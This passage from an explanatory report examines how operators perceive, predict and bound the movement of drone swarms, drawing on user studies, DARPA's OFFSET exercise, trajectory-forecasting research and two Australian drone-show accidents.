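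An operator can recognise a swarm's pattern without being able to project its movement. Someone who correctly answers "flocking" knows that the group will end up flying in a common direction, but may not know which one. In terms of Endsley's levels, the study measured comprehension. Walker tested prediction in a separate experiment.

### When present motion misleads

Once a swarm looks like one object, the obvious way to predict its path is to extend its current motion. This works well if the swarm has settled on a direction, but it fails while the drones are still reaching agreement, because the direction in which most of them are flying is about to change.

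Suppose twelve drones are flying north at 10 metres per second when the operator orders them east. Two are leaders, which receive the order and turn immediately. Each of the other ten closes a tenth of the remaining difference between its velocity and the leaders' every second. (This is the alignment rule with a weight of 0.1; the example ignores the other rules and assumes all the drones stay in range.) After 30 seconds, the ten followers have moved about 86 metres north and 214 metres east. An operator who extrapolated from their motion at the moment of the order would expect them to have moved 300 metres north, an error of about 302 metres. Assuming instead that the whole flock turned at once reduces the error to 122 metres.

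Both errors occur because the operator's mental shortcut doesn't suit a group whose members respond at different times. Chaos isn't the cause, since a pocket calculator is enough to work out the right answer.

*Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019) reports similar evidence. Participants watched groups of triangles, which stood in for robots, and predicted where the centre of the group would be later. Their predictions were more accurate in both place and time when all the triangles moved as one unit than when they followed a leader. In a group that moves as one unit, the centre moves the same way as every member. Followers lag behind a leader, so the group changes shape and its centre moves differently from the leader. Predictions were also better for wave-like paths than for parabolic ones, perhaps because a wave repeats itself.

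The same researchers had found earlier that people misjudge a group's centre even when the group is standing still. People's estimates shifted towards the point where the group seemed to be heading if that point lay inside the group, and away from it if it lay outside. This counts against the more optimistic account of ensemble perception, in which people compute average position and motion easily and without bias. Because the direction of the bias is known, a display can correct it, for example by marking the true centre.

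A closely related study for the Soldier Center recorded the eye movements and clicks of 24 people as they followed groups of triangles on straight, curved and wave-like paths. The triangles again moved either in lockstep or behind a leader. Mobility Engineering Technology describes the design but not the results. Eye movements would help show whether people follow the leader, the centre or a few individual triangles, which would matter to anyone designing a display.

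### The cost of a second command

The delay before a flock agrees also explains neglect benevolence, the effect in which a swarm can do better when its operator waits between commands. A single robot normally does worse the longer its operator neglects it.

Five seconds after an operator orders the same twelve drones to turn east, the followers are heading only about 35 degrees east of north. The operator expected 90 degrees, concludes that the order was too weak, and adds the missing 55 by ordering a heading of 145 degrees, roughly south-east. The leaders turn to 145. After another five seconds, the followers point almost exactly east, so the correction appears to have worked. But they are still copying leaders that are flying south-east, and five seconds later they have swung to 122 degrees. The operator then orders east again, and the followers are back within five degrees of east 29 seconds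 after the first order. If the operator had sent only the first order, they would have got there in 24 seconds.

The two extra orders slowed the turn, although anyone watching at the ten-second mark would have thought they had sped it up. Extra orders can do more harm in a swarm that exchanges information only locally, because a second order may reach some drones before the first has reached others.

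People can learn to wait with practice, as participants did in an experiment on neglect benevolence that Walker cites. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier work in which operators whose display followed Gestalt principles, which describe how people group the things they see, approached the best achievable timing faster than operators who saw only the robots' positions. There is less evidence on training. Roundtree and colleagues note that most studies trained people only enough to use the equipment and did not compare types of training.

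Waiting isn't always right. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) reviews an experiment in which operators moved a swarm through various environments, either by letting it disperse on its own or by setting points for it to go to. The swarm needed human help in places full of obstacles and narrow passages, but performance fell when operators intervened so much that its automatic behaviour had no chance to work. In another experiment, swarms searching simple environments did best with no operator influence. An operator therefore has to distinguish a stuck swarm from a slow one, although the two can look identical in the first few seconds.

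### When drones join or drop out

All of this assumes a swarm of constant size. Real swarms lose drones to faults and enemy fire and may gain others during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how such changes affect the person watching. Participants watched seven-second clips in which drones in four colours flocked across a map and one drone vanished. After each clip, they reported the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The first study had 16 participants and between 4 and 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two from one clip to the next. The second had 18 participants and between 8 and 24 drones, with jumps of up to 16.

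Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. After a small decrease, participants tended to report a higher workload than when they had been watching the smaller number all along, as if the effort of the previous clip lingered. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. When the number changed by eight, these workload differences largely disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease. Participants described large increases as stressful, and one mentioned panic.

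Hunt and colleagues interpret the disappearance as a mental reset and advise designers to add drones gradually. The evidence for a reset is weak. One version of their hypothesis predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the measurements showed the opposite. They also studied small groups of people and reported averages and standard errors without tests of statistical significance. The finding on accuracy is more useful to a military operator, since it suggests that people judge the swarm less accurately just after a large group of reinforcements arrives.

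The task measured how well operators monitored the flock and did not require them to predict where it would go. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could detect a missing drone. But an operator who doesn't notice that a drone is missing lacks the first level of situation awareness, perception, so any prediction they make will start from wrong information about the flock.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

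Field evidence supports Tollast's figure of 100 drones per operator. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme, in which teams sent mixed swarms of drones and ground robots through mock towns on army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

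The commander worked in virtual reality, out of sight of the vehicles, and launched prepared mission plans or gave new tasks such as surveying a building. Every five seconds, an algorithm used heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise to estimate the commander's overall workload from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that level, equivalent to some 31 minutes in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the shifts and lasted at most 4 minutes 15 seconds at a time.

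If the commanders' strain came from the number of vehicles, larger swarms should have produced higher scores. The table gives results for seven of the shifts, with simulated vehicles included in the totals.

| Commander | Shift (November 2021) | Vehicles assigned | Mean workload | Estimates at overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11th, 15:00 | 26, all simulated | 51.9 | 9.5% |
| First | 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 41.7 | 0% |
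| First | 13th, 14:30 | 94 | 44.4 | 2.2% |
| First, sharing with second | 18th, 13:30 | 190 | 42.2 | 0% |
| Second | 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 48.4 | 2.3% |
| Second | 12th, 08:30 | 80 | 48.7 | 3.3% |
| Second | 16th, 10:00 | 121 | 50.5 | 7.7% |

The first commander's worst shift was the one with the fewest vehicles, although the team had no speech recordings that day and used values from a model instead. For the second commander, more than quadrupling the number of vehicles raised the mean by only two points. The commanders' tasks mattered more. The longest spell of overload came on the 17th, when the radio network kept failing and the second commander was struggling to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one at a time was burdensome and that they coped much better when the software chose for them.

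Something like the problem of the hasty second command occurred on the 16th, a day for distinguished visitors. When many vehicles launched together, they often blocked each other. Commanders usually waited for them to sort themselves out, but this time the second commander stepped in early to get the swarm moving. In the first 35 minutes of the shift, 16 per cent of workload estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent for the rest of the shift. The audience may explain part of the difference, since the commander reported high stress and stress inflates some of the measurements.

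These results show that two experts who had helped develop the system could keep about 100 vehicles busy without being overwhelmed for long, but not how well an ordinary soldier would manage. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues took the visual workload figures from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Yet visual workload is what a limit of four or five tracked objects would be expected to raise.

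The OFFSET commanders also had little need to project emergent movement. A central dispatcher passed their orders to the vehicles and often decided which ones should go, and the display could show a vehicle's planned route. By Walker's definition, this is closer to a centrally tasked fleet than to a swarm. They came closest to projecting movement when position updates fell at least half a minute behind and the first commander, who described this as "flying blind", had to keep giving orders. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute.

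### Every drone or a summary

If people see a crowd as one thing, it seems sensible to draw it that way. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree and colleagues compared a display of every individual drone with an abstract one that represented each group as a whole. One operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best site within 500 metres, move its base there, and then repeat the task, while the operator helped with the choice and kept two groups from settling on the same site. Operators and groups performed better together with the abstract display. It also reduced the differences between operators of differing abilities, which matters to an army because it can't select only the most able people.

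But the advantage doesn't carry over to every task. In the follow-up, Roundtree and colleagues paired each display with two decision-making models for the drones and found that no single combination was best. Earlier results were also mixed. Operators did worse with abstract displays than with individual ones when guiding a swarm to a goal while avoiding certain areas, but they did as well or better when perceiving the group's structure or when the radio link had limited capacity.

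The conflict makes sense because the two tasks require different information. An operator choosing a site needs to know how much support each option has among the drones, which is hard to see in a display of 200 moving dots. To keep a swarm away from a village, the operator needs to know where the swarm's edge is, and a single icon may leave out four drones that are straying. A designer could show the swarm's outline and any drone that departs from the common heading, so that the operator has few enough objects to track.

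Displays can also reduce the visual load on operators by using other senses. In one reconnaissance experiment that Roundtree and colleagues review, operators received signals through colour, text, speech and vibration. They detected and identified 99.9 per cent of the signals, with faster responses and a lower workload. That is impressive for detection, but a vibration that reports a turn doesn't indicate where the turn will end.

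### A future the swarm has not settled

Better displays may not help an operator predict a flock's heading while the drones are still settling on one. A display shows the flock's current state, which may not yet determine where the flock will go. In that case, the operator hasn't overlooked anything, and clearer graphics wouldn't reveal the future heading.

The objection fails in the example of the twelve drones. The followers' future heading already exists, because the two leaders are flying it. The operator can see it on a display that highlights the leaders, but not on one that averages all twelve drones.

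A flock without leaders is harder to predict, but the drones' current motion can still determine its future heading. Suppose seven drones fly north and five fly east at the same speed, and every drone hears every other and follows only the alignment rule. Repeated averaging will bring them all to the mean of their starting velocities, about 36 degrees east of north, though no drone starts on that heading. An operator watching two diverging groups would struggle to predict this, but software could calculate the heading at once and draw it as an arrow.

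The objection is right about flocks whose links change as they fly. As in the 10-metre example, the final heading can then depend on details that no display can show accurately. The most that a designer can do is to warn the operator that the matter is still open. A simple measure of agreement is

$$\varphi=\frac{1}{N}\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\right\rVert$$

where $N$ is the number of drones and $v_i$ is the velocity of drone $i$. It equals 1 when all drones fly in the same direction and is close to 0 when their directions cancel out. A low value would be a good reason to distrust any projection based on the flock's present motion, and often a reason to hold back the next order. A high value is less informative. When the two leaders have just turned east and the other ten still fly north, $\varphi$ is 0.85, and the flock is about to make a right-angled turn.

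Researchers could measure how much of the projection gap comes from the operator by giving an operator and a simulation the same positions and headings at the same moment and comparing their errors. The operator is not at fault for errors that the simulation also makes. If only the operator is wrong, the positions and headings were enough to predict the movement, and the remaining question is whether to teach people to use them or have software make the predictions.

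## The view that automated prediction can close the gap

For a friendly swarm, prediction software can use information that an operator cannot get from watching a map. The drones' control program contains the rules and their weights, the drones report their positions and velocities, and the control station records every order. A computer can therefore simulate the swarm's next movements and show the operator the result. In the example of the twelve drones ordered east, it would correctly predict where the followers end up after 30 seconds, while an operator who assumed the followers would keep moving as they are now would be off by about 300 metres.

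This view can hold even if swarms can be chaotic, provided there is a period when people already predict badly but a simulation is still accurate. The exponents for travelling flocks suggest that this period can last tens of seconds.

### The straight line to beat

Prediction software is only worth having if it beats the simplest method, which is to assume that each drone will keep its present velocity:

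$$\hat p(t+\tau)=p(t)+\tau\,v(t)$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the drone's position and velocity, and $\tau$ is how far ahead the forecast extends. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting aircraft paths, treats this constant-velocity forecast as the baseline that any more elaborate model must beat. The forecast needs no training, and engineers also use it in drones. In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026), each drone fits a straight line to its neighbours' recent positions to predict conflicts, without knowing their goals or how their controllers work.

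*Event-Only Drone Trajectory Forecasting with RPM-Modulated Kalman Filtering* (2026) points out that drones usually hold a constant velocity only briefly. But adding acceleration to the formula can make the forecast worse. *SANDO* (2026), which describes a planner for drones among moving obstacles, explains that over a forecast time $\tau$, an error $\delta v$ in velocity shifts the forecast by $\tau\,\delta v$, while an error $\delta a$ in acceleration shifts it by $\tfrac12\,\delta a\,\tau^2$. Over 18 seconds, a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second shifts the forecast by 9 metres, and an acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared shifts it by 81 metres. The planner therefore estimates an obstacle's acceleration while tracking it but leaves the acceleration out when predicting.

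### Running the swarm ahead of time

A forward simulation replaces the straight line with the swarm's own rules. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the present state from the drones' latest reports, allowing for the age of each report.
2. Draw many plausible starting states. If satellite positioning is accurate to about 3 metres, each run shifts every drone by a random error of that size. The runs can also differ in wind and in anything else that the program doesn't know.
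3. Run the rules forward from each starting state, faster than real time, for as far ahead as the operator needs.
4. Group the resulting paths, for example by the side on which the swarm passes an obstacle.
5. Report the share of runs in each group as its probability, and draw a region that contains most of the group's paths, such as 90 per cent of them.

The fourth step matters more than it may seem. In an invented example, a flock is flying towards a building 60 metres wide. In 70 of 100 runs, the flock's centre passes 50 metres to the left of the middle of the building, and in the other 30 it passes 50 metres to the right. The average of the 100 paths lies 20 metres left of the middle, inside the building, where no run went. An operator who saw only the average might order an emergency turn for a flock that was going to avoid the building anyway. A better display would show two corridors,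 marked 70 and 30 per cent. If people are standing to the right of the building, the operator needs to see the less likely corridor.

The 70 per cent is an estimate. With 100 runs, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or about 4.6 percentage points, so another 100 runs could easily give 65 or 75. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, which an ordinary computer can manage for a few dozen drones. Rare outcomes need many more runs, because an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

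### Forecasting the end of a mission

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a swarm will reach a stated condition by a deadline, without predicting its paths. That is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether the swarm will finish in time. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, applied the method to a simulated mission in which 3 to 10 drones had to deliver 40 parcels in six minutes, with 180 people taking turns as operator.

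Their model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and a rate for each possible jump between them. Each drone is in the hub or in one of 8 regions, and its battery is at one of 5 levels: full, high, mid, low or critical. A drone with a parcel moves outwards from region to region until it reaches its destination, then comes back. Its battery drains while it is away, and at the critical level it has to return to the hub to recharge.

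In an ordinary chain of this kind, a jump with rate $\lambda$ happens within time $t$ with probability $1-e^{-\lambda t}$. This formula poorly describes a drone crossing a region. If the crossing takes 10 seconds on average, the formula gives the drone an 18 per cent chance of crossing within 2 seconds. In preliminary tests, Abioye and colleagues found that the drones' timings did not follow this pattern. They therefore split each jump into four stages, each with rate $4\lambda$, so that the total time follows an Erlang distribution. The average is still 10 seconds, but the chance of crossing within 2 seconds drops to about 0.9 per cent. More stages would make the timing more regular but take longer to compute.

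During the mission, the software loads the drones' current regions and battery levels into the model and asks for

$$P\,[\text{all parcels delivered within time } T\,]$$

PRISM, a program for checking such models, estimates this probability by simulating the rest of the mission many times and counting the successes. The software finds the $T$ at which the probability reaches 0.99, adds it to the current time and shows the operator the result as the estimated completion time. This method is also a forward simulation, but each run moves drones between a handful of regions and battery levels instead of along paths.

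The software repeats the calculation with one drone more and one fewer, so the operator can see how each change would affect the mission's time and cost before deciding. Few people could work that out while watching a map. In this mission, $n$ drones cost $0.1n^2+1.3$ pounds per second, so six cost £4.90 per second and seven cost £6.20. If the model predicts that six drones need another 200 seconds and seven need 170, adding the seventh would save 30 seconds but raise the cost of the rest of the mission from £980 to £1,054.

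The 0.99 rule is designed to display a late finishing time. If most simulated missions end within 150 seconds but one in a hundred takes longer than 200, the operator sees 200. This suits a strict deadline, but an operator who mistakes the figure for the most likely finishing time may pay for a drone the mission doesn't need.

The model's regions are far too coarse to show whether a drone will fly over a village. Prediction was also easier than it would be with a real swarm. The simulator centrally assigned each free drone to the nearest delivery, so there was no flocking to predict. Abioye and colleagues removed random drone failures to spare the participants stress. They also matched the model's movement and battery rates to the simulator's settings, but nobody can look up the equivalent rates for a real swarm.

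### Learning from recorded flights

Even the owner of a swarm doesn't have a complete description of it. The control program includes the alignment weight, but not the effect of air pushed down by one drone's rotors onto another, or message delays behind a hill. A learned predictor can learn these effects from recordings.

Many learned predictors for groups are graph neural networks, in which each robot is a node and each interaction is an edge between two nodes. In simplified form, a network of this kind computes

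$$m_{ji}=\phi(h_j,h_i),\qquad h_i'=\rho\Big(h_i,\ \sum_j m_{ji}\Big)$$

where $h_i$ describes robot $i$, including its position and velocity. The function $\phi$ works out the influence of robot $j$ on robot $i$, and $\rho$ combines all the influences into robot $i$'s next state, $h_i'$. Both functions are small neural networks, which training adjusts until the predicted states match the recorded ones. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a path. Reynolds's rules have the same form, since each drone adds up one contribution from every neighbour, so this design suits swarms well.

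*Clone Swarms* (Zhou, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, SwarmNet, trained on 50,000 simulated demonstrations of five robots flocking towards a goal around an obstacle. It was trained to predict at most 10 steps ahead. In tests at 40 steps, its typical error was about 1.7 times the change in a robot's state during a single step, or 3.2 times if it was not given the obstacle's position. A version trained on only 1,000 demonstrations predicted that one robot would go straight through the obstacle. Another version randomly switches off some of its connections in each run, so it gives a range of forecasts for the same start. For one robot, these forecasts split between the left and right of the obstacle, much like the corridors around the building.

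Later work suggests that such networks track a group better than they track its individual members. Linot, Hang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical equivariant graph neural networks for forecasting collective motion*, simulated two to five clusters of 10 to 20 vortices, which move one another much as whirlpools do. Their network linked each vortex to the others in its cluster but treated every other cluster as a single point. Over 50 test cases, it tracked the clusters' centres far better than a network that linked every vortex to every other, but the two tracked individual vortices about equally well. *A Call to Lagrangian Action* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,000 simulated flock members. The model learned from 50 snapshots of the members' positions. Over the next 50, it correctly forecast when the flock would spread out and draw together, but it lost some of the finer detail.

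A network can also recover the rules themselves. *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks* (2024) describes training on a simulation of 1,792 flock members of 16 types, without telling the network which member belonged to which type. Apart from a few outliers with errors above 25 per cent, it recovered the settings of the interactions well. An engineer could use this to check whether drones in the air really follow the weights in their program. (Inferring a hostile swarm's rules is much harder.)

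### Error figures from real robots

The most relevant test on real drones is small. In *Diffusion-based 4D Trajectory Prediction and Distributed Control for UAV Swarms*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,900 frames of three drones flying in formation, on average 1.3 to 5.8 metres apart, in urban, factory, rural and indoor settings. Their predictor uses 8 frames to predict the next 12. It makes a rough forecast along each axis, then corrects it with a diffusion model, a network that produces its answer by gradually removing noise. It is not a graph network. Li and colleagues don't say how long the 12 frames last, but at the 20 samples per second of one of their control tests, they would last 0.6 seconds, which is far less warning than an operator needs.

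Sural, Kekeh and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Scalable Long Horizon Multi-Agent Motion Forecasting*, predicted motion much further ahead. They used a month of records from a centrally tasked fleet of Amazon warehouse robots, with 24 days for training and 6 for testing, and mostly studied the ten robots that moved most. The table compares their method's average position errors over the whole forecast with those of a simpler method.

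| Test | Learned model | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: three drones, 12 frames | 0.15 m | 0.31 m |
| Li and colleagues: a different dataset, no retraining | 0.86 m | 1.32 m |
| Sural and colleagues: ten robots, 60 seconds | 0.77 m | 0.98 m |
| Sural and colleagues: ten robots, 4 minutes | 2.82 m | 7.67 m |

The simpler method for the drones is a Kalman filter, which combines a simple model of motion with noisy measurements. For the warehouse robots, it is a set of equations that turns a robot's speed and rate of turning into a path. Neither method is plain constant velocity. A more advanced Kalman filter had an average error of 0.18 metres, within 3 centimetres of the average for Li and colleagues' model, but at the last frame its error was 0.52 metres, compared with 0.27 for the model. The last-frame error is more useful to an operator, who wants to know where the drones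 will be at the end of the forecast.

The learned models performed best in every comparison, but their lead shrank on new data. On the second drone dataset, the model's advantage over the Kalman filter fell from 52 to 35 per cent. That dataset contains no drones flying together, so it can't be used to test whether the model had learned how drones affect one another. Li and colleagues also show a failure in which errors built up while the drones were turning tightly and interacting strongly, which is when operators need help most. They suspect that a model trained on fixed formations may not capture sudden changes in how drones interact.

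In the warehouse study, knowing where the robots were meant to go improved the forecast far more than the choice of model did. Without that information, the model's error at 60 seconds was 7.29 metres, more than nine times as large as with it. Replacing the simple equations with a neural network had improved the forecast by only 21 centimetres. This favours predicting one's own machines, whose destinations an operator is more likely to know.

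But the figure makes the method look better than it is. The robots' planned velocities were missing from the records, so Sural and colleagues used the velocities at which the robots later moved, which gave the model information about the movement it was supposed to predict. A warehouse could supply planned velocities instead, though they would match the real movement less closely. A swarm may have no planned velocities, because the drones' future velocities depend on interactions that haven't happened yet.

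### Larger swarms and longer forecasts

A graph network applies the same functions to every pair of robots, so in principle it can predict a swarm of any size. *Learning to Swarm with Knowledge-Based Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) tested a learned controller in larger simulated swarms than it had trained on. The robots' velocities became less aligned as the swarm grew from 10 to 90, and from some starting positions a predicted swarm of 100 broke into smaller groups. A forecast like that could lead an operator to try to reunite a swarm that would have stayed together.

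The warehouse model had a lower error with 100 robots than with ten because many of the 100 were parked, not because it predicted movement better. Sural and colleagues divided the 100 robots into ten groups by starting position and ran the ten-robot model on each group without retraining. The error was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.77 for ten robots. On average, no more than half of the 100 robots moved in any given minute, and a parked robot is very easy to predict. The method also ignores any influence between robots in different groups.

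Another reason long forecasts are harder than short ones is that each predicted step becomes the input for the next. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes networks whose links stay fixed from those whose links change. When links change, errors in the nodes and errors in the links make each other worse. In a swarm, if the model misplaces a drone, it also gives that drone the wrong neighbours, which throws its predicted path off further.

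A test that keeps correcting the model can hide errors that build up over time. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on simulating flows of grains, compares short runs that restart from the true state every 20 steps with long runs that are never corrected. A model that passes only the short test has learned the local movements but cannot reliably combine them into a longer prediction. Swarm predictors should have to stay accurate without correction for at least as many seconds as the operator needs.

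### Old positions and wrong weights

If position reports take 2 seconds to arrive and the drones fly at 15 metres per second, every marker is 30 metres behind its drone. A program can start its simulation at the time of the report, but a warning 18 seconds ahead then requires a 20-second forecast. Reports of different ages cause more trouble, because two drones flying side by side can appear 30 metres apart if one report is fresh and the other is 2 seconds old. The program will then assign them the wrong neighbours.

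Sural and colleagues had this problem with robots that reported their positions at different moments within each second. They fitted smooth curves through the records and used the curves to estimate where every robot was at the same instant. This works well for old data, where later reports are available, but a live forecast has to start before the next report arrives.

Using a longer history doesn't necessarily help. In *SCT-MOT*, Chu, Song and colleagues (2026) predicted drones' positions in video partly from the group's average position and velocity. When they extended the history from 8 frames to 16, tracking got worse on both datasets they used for this test. They suggest that outdated information is one likely cause.

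A forecast can also be wrong because the program has the wrong rules. Suppose it assumes that the ten followers in the earlier example reduce the difference between their velocity and their leaders' by 10 per cent every second, but lost radio messages lower the actual figure to 8 per cent. After 30 seconds, the followers are about 106 metres north and 194 metres east of where they started, 27 metres from the forecast. An inexact model can still be useful, since extending the followers' present motion would miss by about 275 metres.

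But the 27 metres would be hard to notice in advance. If all 100 runs use the same wrong weight, their forecasts will be close together and all wrong. The program can avoid some of this false confidence by varying the weights between runs as well as the positions. It can also compare its last few forecasts with what the swarm then did, and widen its predicted regions if the swarm keeps ending up outside them.

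### When the operator acts on the forecast

Suppose the program forecasts that the swarm will cross the village boundary in 40 seconds, so the operator turns it back. The forecast was useful, but anyone who compares it with the recorded path will count it as a mistake because the swarm never crossed.

The forecast described only what would happen if the operator gave no further orders, and the display should make that clear. The display can also show what would happen after each order the operator is considering, as the parcel model does for adding a drone. In the earlier example of the hasty second command, a simulation could have shown the operator beforehand that the correction would delay the turn.

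Interventions also make the program's accuracy harder to measure. If engineers judge the program only on flights in which nobody intervened, they leave out most of the flights in which it forecast danger. To check those forecasts, they can let a simulated swarm continue without the intervention, or run exercises in which crossing the boundary does no harm.

### Checking the probabilities

Both Li and colleagues and Sural and colleagues report average error in metres, which doesn't show whether a forecast such as "a 70 per cent chance that the swarm will go left" is reliable. Engineers test this by checking calibration. They collect all the occasions on which the program gave a probability of about 70 per cent and count how often the event happened. In a well-calibrated program it happens about 70 per cent of the time, and the same should hold at every other probability. Similarly, a 90 per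 cent region should contain the swarm's true position in about 90 per cent of cases, both at 5 seconds ahead and at 20.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If swarms pass left of a certain building on 70 per cent of flights, a program that always gives 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated and tells the operator nothing about today's flight. The Brier score also rewards a program for telling flights apart:

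$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(p_k-o_k)^2$$

Here $p_k$ is the forecast probability in case $k$, and $o_k$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In this example, a program that always gives 70 per cent scores 0.21. A program that gives 90 per cent for half of the flights and 50 per cent for the other half scores 0.17 if the event happens at those rates in each half.

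A program can be well calibrated overall and still make dangerous errors in particular conditions. Suppose it forecasts a 70 per cent chance that the swarm will go left on each of 100 calm days and 100 windy ones. If the swarm goes left on 90 of the calm days and 50 of the windy ones, the total is 140 out of 200, exactly 70 per cent, but the forecast was too low in calm weather and too high in wind. Engineers therefore have to check calibration separately for different winds, swarm sizes and behaviours, which takes many flights. Forecasts made a second apart on one flight hardly count as separate tests, because the wind is the same and they cover mostly the same period.

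Checking a high probability takes an especially large number of missions. If the parcel model's 0.99 is right, about one mission in a hundred should finish after the displayed time. But even if the true figure were 0.97, a hundred missions would have a 5 per cent chance of including no late ones.

Conditions that never occurred in the tests are the hardest case, because no record of calibration covers them. Li and colleagues compared methods of correcting for disturbances in a controller that keeps drones at a set distance. Most of the learned methods worked well under bell-curve noise. When occasional disturbances were extreme, two of them left the drones oscillating or at the wrong distance, while the diffusion model kept the distance under control. A forecaster trained in light winds might likewise keep producing narrow regions in a storm or under jamming. Software can warn the operator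 that the wind or the rate of lost messages is outside the range in its records, but it cannot then calculate how far to widen the region. Even in familiar weather, a perfectly calibrated 95 per cent region will miss the swarm one time in twenty.

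## The view that swarms should be bounded rather than forecast

A forecast region that misses the swarm one time in twenty may be good enough for planning a search, but few people would accept that error rate for armed drones near a village. The operator there would rather know that no drone can reach the village, whatever path the swarm takes. Engineers call such a guaranteed limit a bound.

The main argument for bounds is that they require much less knowledge than forecasts. To predict a flock's path, a program needs the drones' positions, the right weights for their rules and some idea of the wind. To work out how far the flock could get, it needs only the positions and the top speed. This bound is equally reliable for chaotic and orderly flocks, and it still holds if a neural network that nobody fully understands is steering the drones.

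### How far a drone can get

In $t$ seconds, a drone with top speed $v$ stays within a circle around its starting point. The circle's radius and area are

$$r=vt,\qquad A=\pi r^2$$

A drone that can fly at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres of its starting point after 30 seconds, an area of about 1.13 square kilometres. After a minute, the area is four times as large. For a swarm, a program draws such a circle around every drone. A swarm that starts out 200 metres across could be anywhere in an area of about 1.54 square kilometres after 30 seconds.

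These circles are very loose, since a flock flying steadily north will not end up 600 metres to the south. But a loose bound is enough for many decisions. In the earlier example of the wood and the village, the operator needed 18 seconds to turn the swarm, which covers 270 metres in that time. If the nearest drone is 400 metres from the village boundary, the operator can wait another 8 seconds without a forecast. The drawback is that the same rule causes false alarms, such as making a flock turn away when it is flying parallel to the boundary, 250 metres away, and was never going to cross.

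The drone is certain to stay inside the circle only if 20 metres per second is its top speed over the ground. If that is its top speed through the air, a wind of 10 metres per second shifts the circle 300 metres downwind in half a minute, and the drone can get up to 900 metres away.

A geofence is a much tighter bound. The drone's autopilot stores a boundary, compares it with the drone's position, and turns the drone back or lands it if it gets too close. A fence with a radius of 200 metres encloses about 0.13 square kilometres, a ninth of the area the drone could otherwise reach in 30 seconds, and the area doesn't grow with time. But a drone that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 50 metres before it stops, so the autopilot has to trigger the stop at a radius of 150 metres.

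The fence also has to work on every drone. If each fence works on 99.9 per cent of missions and failures are independent, all the fences in a swarm of 100 will work on only about 90 per cent of missions. But failures are often correlated, because a single gale or radio fault can affect every drone at once.

### Two shows that went wrong

Accidents at two Australian drone shows illustrate how fences fail. A fence is supposed to contain drones whatever determines their paths, so a show is a fair test of one. The accidents reveal little about emergent behaviour, however, because light-show drones follow preset paths.

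An operator lost 427 of 500 drones in the harbour at Melbourne's Docklands in July 2023. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, describes the virtual fence around the swarm. A drone that crossed the fence would automatically head back to the launch site. If it stayed outside, its motors would shut off and it would fall. The public therefore had to keep out of an exclusion zone beyond the fence. The operator calculated the zone's width for a drone flying at its maximum operating speed, with a tailwind at the drone's limit of 8 metres per second. The required width was about 24 metres for a drone at a height of 30 metres, and 70 metres for one at 122 metres.

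The pilot had measured 62 metres between the show area and a public jetty, and set the fence 8 to 15 metres outside the show area. This left an exclusion zone of 47 to 54 metres, narrower than even the operator's own table required for a show reaching a height of 126 metres. The wind then rose to more than twice the drones' limit, drones collided, and several crossed the fence. The ATSB calculated that the zone would have needed to be over 100 metres wide in that wind.

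The emergency commands also depended on the wind. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but many drones could not do so even at full power and sank into the water. Returning home can be safe for one drone, but ordering hundreds home together would probably have caused more collisions, because the drones had no sensors for avoiding each other.

Still, the accident partly supports relying on bounds. The pilot only had to notice that the wind had passed 8 metres per second, not predict how 500 drones would move in a gale. The control screen displayed the wind speed, but it gave no alarm, and the crew didn't know the display was there. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had seen the reading. An operator relying on a bound mainly has to check that its assumptions still hold, which is often much easier than predicting the swarm's movement.

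The second failure happened over Sydney's Cockle Bay on 25 May 2026, during the Vivid Sydney festival. According to Cove's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash*, 89 of the 1,000 drones fell, six of them onto boardwalks and a bridge. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unexpected change in the radio frequency that the drones rely on at launch, but nobody has officially established the cause. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year.

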